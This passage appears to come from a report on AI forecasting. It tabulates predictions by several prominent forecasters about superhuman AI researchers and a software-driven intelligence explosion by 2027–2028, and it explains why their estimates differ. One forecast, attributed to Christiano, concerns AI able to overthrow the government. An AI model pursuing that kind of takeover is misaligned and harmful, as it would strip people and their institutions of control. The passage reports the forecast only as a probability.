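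Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
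| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | One in three | No slowing down |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | Over 50% | None stated |
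| Erdil | Explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | About 20% | None stated |

The forecasts can't be averaged because they are about different events. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 and find that the pace of progress only doubles. The first forecast would then come true, but Kokotajlo's might not. The forecasters are also a few prominent people rather than a sample of AI researchers, and most of them have argued for years that AI could soon be dangerous.

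Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether the loop through software alone is strong enough to cause an explosion. In the explosion Erdil describes, AI systems would use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. For that to happen, the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three numbers would have to stay above 1 through a very large improvement, and Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

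Erdil doubts there will be a sudden explosion, but he still expects AI to transform the economy. His median date for full automation is 2040, seven years before ESPAI respondents' combined 50% date for HLMI. Patel reports that for 2027 he expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even if Kokotajlo were right about AI research that year, robots at that level would be far from able to do every physical job, so the two years in ESPAI's questions would not have begun.
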